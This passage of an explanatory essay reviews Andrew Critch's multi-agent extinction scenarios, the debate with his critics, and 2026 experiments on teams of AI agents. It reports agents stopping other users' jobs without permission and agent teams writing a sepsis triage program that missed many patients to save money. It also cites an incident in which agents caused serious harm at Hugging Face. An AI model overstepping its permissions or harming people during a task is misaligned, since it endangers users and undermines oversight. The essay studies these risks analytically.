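The answer therefore depends on what it costs to protect people. The last row is close to the present world saving rate, which Christiano put at 25%, so a society that kept its current habits would lose nearly all its relative influence, even though it became ten times richer. But it could save more, because if people now consume 75% of what the world produces, the same standard of living would take less than 1% of output once the economy had grown 100-fold. Christiano's case is strong if the cost of protecting people stays roughly fixed, but weaker if competitors damage the air and water, because that cost then rises with the economy.

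"Slowly" here is also relative to economic growth, which can be fast. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 300 years at 3% a year, but just over 13 years if the economy doubles annually. Christiano thought that war and insecure property rights would be more serious threats than differences in saving, since a conqueror can seize in a year what would take generations to gain by saving more.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, and described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture forms that cares mainly about efficiency and power. It makes A more productive, so B has to keep up, most easily by investing in the subculture or copying it. The change is too gradual to make the leaders of A and B negotiate. Because the copies share simple values, they may cooperate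 with one another more easily than A and B do. Critch took this last idea from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, who had suggested that groups with unified values might coordinate better.

Christiano asked why the subculture would be more productive, given that people who care about human flourishing can also invest. He also doubted that the copies would cooperate. American and Chinese widget makers might both care only about making widgets, but an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would do worse than one that charged for them. Critch replied that two monopolies able to negotiate quickly might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. But humane companies could make the same deal, since it is ordinary trade. Christiano had asked for a concrete form of cooperation available only to the ruthless, and Critch did not give one. A ruthless culture could well spread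 by copying once it had an advantage, but no one in the thread showed where that advantage would come from.

### Could aligned AI systems work out how to cooperate?

Kosoy granted that several aligned systems might produce an outcome worse for all their users than some available alternative, and that better design might prevent this. But she doubted that people would have to solve this problem themselves, because they could ask their aligned systems to design cooperative successors. Even an uncooperative system would have reason to rewrite itself to cooperate if it saw even a small chance that its rivals would do the same. She thought it plausible that cooperation would then require little more than solving alignment for one user and one system, though she called for more research.

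Another commenter applied this to the company boards in Critch's scenario, asking why an automated chief executive that can see all the companies heading for disaster wouldn't tell its board and propose an agreement with the others. Many chief executives would presumably reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is a good one, because Critch's companies already negotiate faster and more creatively than people do, and it would be odd if they couldn't also negotiate an agreement that saved their owners' lives.

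Critch's explanation is that competition selects the parts of each company that bargain quickly over simple things. A third commenter tried to make such a failure precise by imagining two AI systems that each give 90% weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Suppose training has taught them to play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither can do better by changing only its own. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless fight for resources that ruins the Earth, the two nearly aligned systems would destroy what they both mostly value. The commenter also gave two reasons this might not happen. A system that does what its users would approve of would refuse to play that way, and a system that bargains this badly would probably also be bad at gaining resources.

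Kosoy's argument also depends on whether the systems can check one another. If they can read each other's code, as in the program equilibrium that Critch and Krueger describe, a system can promise, at little risk, to cooperate only with others that cooperate. Companies that keep their software secret can't offer this assurance as easily. A regulator might see even an honest agreement to slow down as a cartel. The AI systems that start the race may also be less capable than the ones that could end it. One answer from a later discussion is that developers should build systems that suit society from the start, because it is risky to build unsuitable ones and hope they realise that their users would want them changed.

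Newer versions of Kosoy's idea describe the agreement in more detail. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a third AI system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. One critic of stories about competition cited the scenario to argue that coordination should be fairly easy if alignment is solvable. Such an enforcer would protect people only if the systems that designed it had that goal, so the example supports the critics' view that alignment matters most. It also shows how much control people would have to give up, since not even Consensus-1's makers could order it to stop.

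### Governments with honest advisers

Shulman expected governments to step in. In 2021 the United States produced over $20 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total that he put at over $130 trillion. (The world figure seems to be adjusted for price differences and China's does not, so the comparison understates China's share.) AI and computing were even more concentrated than economic output. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

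Shulman argued that if a government's own AI is aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, it will tell the country's leaders that they are going to die along with everyone else. The leaders can then suppress a dangerous company at home. Internationally, only a handful of powers have to agree, and they are rich enough to be cautious and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He concluded that reasonably effective alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk", unless AI lets tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before anyone can prevent it.

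Shulman compared the leaders' motive to the fear of nuclear war and contrasted it with the altruism that climate policy requires. The comparison fits some of Critch's stories better than others. Leaders know in advance that starting a nuclear war would kill them within hours. The Production Web makes people richer for years before it harms them, and each country gains from hosting its companies, so for most of that time it is more like burning fossil fuels than nuclear war. Honest advisers would help by explaining early how the process ends, but leaders have often acted slowly on climate change despite accurate forecasts.

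Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese culture would avoid a race to the bottom. Critch himself gave at least a 10% chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would progressively give up control over their technology until humanity went extinct against its will. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a "unipolar" takeover, in which a single power or system seizes the world. Both figures had fallen considerably in about three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. The 10% was a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the much higher figure he gave in 2024. Shulman didn't give a number, but said that the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though they probably wouldn't.

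A commenter then offered a version of Flash War in which nobody knowingly takes such a risk. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are mostly trying to help them but are bad at strategy. The systems recommend threatening automatic retaliation and sincerely assure the leaders that this won't lead to catastrophe. Something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

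Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, and he expected that any AI powerful enough to run a war would forecast the danger well. The commenter answered that a system's success in other fields could mislead its users, and that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Once fighting began, leaders might also fear that they would lose the war if they took back control.

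The military systems in this example try to do what their users want and fail, which shows that trying is not enough. The example doesn't refute Shulman's argument, but the argument holds only if advisers are competent as well as honest and leaders can tell whether they are. The commenter suggested that leaders might be able to tell only because researchers had already developed tests of how AI systems behave in conflicts with one another.

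### Whom the aligned systems would serve

Kulveit and colleagues' thesis of gradual disempowerment is harder to answer in this way, because it doesn't require any company to betray its shareholders. AI could serve its owners faithfully while everyone else lost their wages and political influence. Christiano came close to this point in 2021, when Critch said that many people feel used by their employers. Christiano replied that the economy serves some people better than others, and called this an important complaint but separate from Critch's story about shareholders. Something like that complaint is central to Kulveit and colleagues' thesis.

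The usual answer is redistribution. Christiano noted that taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than the differences he calculated. In a later forum discussion of an AI-driven economic crisis, one participant argued that a government with a booming economy and the power to tax it has little to worry about. Another replied that the new production would be harder to tax than wages. Governments can easily see a payroll, but an automated company may be able to move its profits to whichever country taxes them least. Aligned AI could also help tax inspectors, so the outcome would depend on whether they or the companies had better systems, and on whether countries cooperated.

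Some people who expect alignment to succeed still fear what people would do with aligned AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concerns AI that faithfully follows the intentions of particular people. Its author thinks this is achievable, especially for systems built around language models, but was unsure about continuing to help with alignment until the consequences were clearer. After a long discussion, none of the proposed remedies seemed workable, but the author thought humanity could survive a handful of superintelligences if a few governments controlled them. One commenter repeated Shulman's hope that superhuman advisers would warn their users against treating the situation as winner-take-all.

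A related worry is that human cooperation may be a poor guide to how people with advanced AI systems would treat each other. People cooperate partly because nobody can do much alone, but a sufficiently advanced AI system might not need partners. Its user would then have less to gain from a deal and more to gain from attacking first. This worry applies even if every system is perfectly aligned, and giving everyone such a system would increase the danger.

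Keeping the number small creates a different danger. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that a future in which a few unelected people control humanity would be bad even if everyone were comfortable. It urges caution about measures that hand more control to a supposedly good AI, reduce competition among AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a select few. This is a problem for Critch, who wants to ease competitive pressure, and for critics such as Shulman, who relies on power being concentrated in a few states. The post accepts restrictions if they are narrow and address specific, measurable risks. Such restrictions would suit Flash War much better than the Production Web. The danger in Flash War comes from an identifiable weapons system, while each company in the Production Web looks harmless on its own and the damage becomes measurable only late in the story.

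## Whether separate research on groups of AI systems is needed now

Someone could accept everything Critch says about the danger and still think new researchers should work on alignment. His argument that some of them should work on other problems depends on which research companies will fund anyway, and on whether early research makes later regulation easier.

Critch made this case in November 2020, four months before he published the Production Web story. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he gave ten existing fields scores out of ten, which he called entirely subjective. In the selection below, "helpfulness" is how much new work in a field would help prevent extinction or something comparably bad, and "educational value" is how much someone worried about that risk would learn from the field.

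| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several AI agents by trial and error in a shared environment) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one decision) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
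| Interpretability (making an AI system's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability (making it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does) | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

### Work that companies will pay for

Companies need AI that does what its users want, so they have good reason to fund preference learning and other alignment work. Critch infers that one more researcher would add little to this work and would do more good on problems involving many stakeholders. He also repeats his warning that progress on alignment brings powerful AI into use sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He sees the value of alignment work for existential safety as mainly educational.

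Critch compared this worry to one he had in 2011. After a presentation by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, he came to believe that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research, but AI researchers told him it was too soon to think about alignment. Now alignment researchers were telling him the same about research on groups of AI systems. He was right about deep learning, but that is only weak evidence about what the next researcher should work on.

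But companies may release AI that is less reliable than humanity needs, as Critch conceded to Christiano, and extra alignment researchers could help make it reliable enough. The need for more research on a problem depends on how hard the problem is and how much harm a failure would do, as well as on how neglected it is.

### Making rules possible in advance

Critch also argues from what he calls governance demands, meaning social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society. Governments rarely require something that looks technically impossible. Companies can easily say that nobody could comply with a proposed rule if the necessary method is ten years of research away, but that excuse is much less convincing once the method exists. Researchers can therefore make a future law more likely by publishing methods before anyone demands them, provided they don't exaggerate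 how well the methods work.

Critch scored interpretability and accountability highly because AI companies lacked the kind of oversight that drug companies have. Drug companies need certification to develop synthetic viruses, have to follow standard safety procedures, and must let outsiders audit them, and AI companies faced nothing similar in 2020. He valued computational social choice because he expected the economy to become too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to enforce rules that people had agreed on for other algorithms.

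The argument works best when a lack of technology prevents a rule. In the variant of the Production Web with automated banks, countries relax their rules to attract business, not because they lack a way to enforce them. Better auditing software would make strict rules cheaper, but a country could still gain by setting looser rules than its neighbours.

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 because he expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines. Even research on cooperation might help the machines work together at people's expense. In 2021, however, he recommended the field to researchers worried about extinction. The two positions are compatible if he wanted those researchers to learn from the field, which he had given 6 for educational value. But he also said in the comments that his stories justified more research in a group of fields that included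 this one, which is harder to reconcile with a score of 2.

### What Critch was asking for

Kosoy took the 2021 post as a call for a new kind of alignment research. Critch replied that he wanted more work in existing fields, including social choice, fairness and transparency, and that he would not call any of it alignment. He did not want alignment researchers to quit. He told Christiano that companies still needed people like him, and that his advice was for newcomers who had not yet chosen a subject. One commenter answered, fairly, that telling newcomers not to choose alignment is close to telling people not to work on it.

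Christiano was sceptical of most of the technical work Critch proposed. He thought reasonably well-aligned AI systems would have much the same trouble coordinating as people do, so he thought it more valuable to help existing people and institutions coordinate than to work on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch agreed that this help mattered but thought Christiano underrated what technology could contribute. He gave the example of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically and publicly.

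Shulman thought that aligned AI systems could do the technical work once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. Critch had already rejected a similar idea in 2020, when he called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people who had never studied those questions couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable. This is a good reason to have some human experts, but it doesn't show that the field needs to be large.

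Shah thought a researcher's own interest in a topic mattered more than which of the two was better on average, though he leaned towards alignment for technical work. Critch agreed emphatically about personal interest. By then they disagreed mostly about what to recommend to someone with no preference.

### How the field grew

In 2021 Critch predicted that researchers worried about extinction would neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years. A related field was already forming. In December 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on how AI systems could help people and machines cooperate. It came out a month after Critch's scores, so Dafoe and his colleagues must have started work on it before they could have read them. Critch later praised the agenda for bringing fields together in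 the way he had hoped to see.

A larger report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, followed in 2025, published through the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its contributors included Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The report sorted failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considered the possibility that general AI will emerge from many agents working together before any single system achieves it.

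In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million in funding for researchers worldwide, jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The reasoning in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* is close to Critch's argument from neglect. The foundation expects market forces to solve some multi-agent safety problems and wants to pay for work on the rest. It lists *Distributional AGI Safety* first among three papers that inspired the fund.

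Critch's forecast held up fairly well, although the words "at least" made it easy to satisfy. Google DeepMind said it had spent the past decade on individual models. Critch's contribution to the change is harder to judge. Two of the most relevant experiments of 2026 do not cite him. Both build on earlier tests of AI agents, and one also builds on research into how human groups fail.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

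*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a small version of the multi/multi case. In each of 77 scenarios, several users wanted different things from a shared resource. Either one AI agent served all the users or each user had a separate agent. Some teams of separate agents could exchange messages and others could not. In Critch and Krueger's terms, this compares multi/single with multi/multi delegation. The experiment used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, usually with 20 runs of each scenario.

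Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. These are the results for two Claude models in three of them, with teams that could exchange messages:

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, against the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Queue for adding software changes before a deadline | Value of changes added, against the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
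| Full clinic calendar, with patient details arriving in pieces | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% / 70% | 60% / 45% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or made a shared booking, and one user had a particular request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

When the computing-budget team grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so interfering with one user's jobs often helped the group as a whole.

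Letting agents message one another did not solve the problem. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 70% when their agents could message one another and 81% when they could not, though they could still read shared patient notes. In the shared orders, one agent nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view only about half to two-thirds of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the runs kept the request, compared with 46% of plain reruns.

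Other remedies were also specific to particular tasks. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team to 95%, higher than a coordinator that had not received them. Adding an agent to lead the team helped with the computing budget but barely helped with the shared orders.

The experiment shows that giving every user a capable agent doesn't guarantee a good result for the users as a group. It is weak evidence about extinction, because most of these failures were clumsy and better procedures fixed many of them, whereas the companies in the Production Web are dangerous because they coordinate so well with one another. The coordinator could also see every user's request, which rival companies or countries would be unlikely to accept.

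### Teams that nobody felt responsible for

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied agents that all worked for the same side. They gave programming tasks either to one agent or to a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

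The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% and discharging everyone else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams often chose money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to weigh misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. These results show no clear trend for predicting how more capable models will behave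 in teams.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On average, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. When the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the gap shrank to about 4 points. In the news task, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

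Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead. The lead was a coder whom the manager put in charge of the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. A similar combination worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

These results support Critch's general point that aligning each member does not align the group. They also give his critics some support, because the remedy relies on an agent that faithfully does its assigned job. The remedy was easy to apply because one owner controlled the whole team. Nobody could appoint a safety lead for all the rival companies in the Production Web. The nearest equivalent would be a regulator with authority over them, which governments would first have to agree to create.

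Groups of agents have also done damage outside such experiments. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents caused serious harm at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But those agents shared the goal of solving a security task, so the incident provides little evidence about the competition between owners that drives most of Critch's stories.

Both experiments came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI agents and has a commercial interest in making teams of them work well. By Critch's 2020 reasoning, that interest makes such research less likely to stay neglected, and the research could speed up the arrival of the machine fleets he worried about. Companies have much less reason to study how to stop a race among themselves.

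### Critch's position since 2024

In a June 2024 post, Critch argued that no field of technical research is sure to help humanity, because the value of an advance, including one in alignment, depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A company that gets better at making AI follow instructions can release products sooner and build its own tools faster. Critch did not think speed was always bad, and he was glad that GPT-4 had reached the public quickly because it showed people what was coming. One reader objected that research on obedience could still do more good than harm on average, especially if AI that nobody controls is a bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people.

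That October, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch explained why he was spending most of his time on a healthcare company. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities and die as a result. This was in addition to the 50% chance of a gradual handover to AI, for a total of 85%. He thought the first danger was no longer neglected, at least among people who worried about such risks, but the second still was.

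His explanation of the second danger had changed too, and now emphasised "successionism", a willingness to let machines replace humanity. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate this, and guessed from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that the share among AI developers might be as high as 10%. An AI system that helped such a person would be doing what its user wanted. This explanation avoids Christiano's question about why aligned companies would betray their shareholders, but it relies heavily on Critch's impressions of people he has met. A reader replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the greater difficulty would be convincing them that it was coming.

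Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. He hopes they will lobby for human interests as other industries lobby for their own. An April 2026 copy of his website, on Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch* page, still listed him as chief executive of the healthcare business and a researcher at CHAI.

Another reader asked how people could keep such influence without economic, political or military power. In the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch answered that they could not, and would need to keep some economic power. He expected businesses to do much of the work of preserving it. A later reader remained unconvinced and thought he had never made the full case. The plan is most vulnerable to the danger that Kulveit and colleagues see. If people lose their wages, the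 industries that serve them lose paying customers, and then lack the money to lobby on anyone's behalf.
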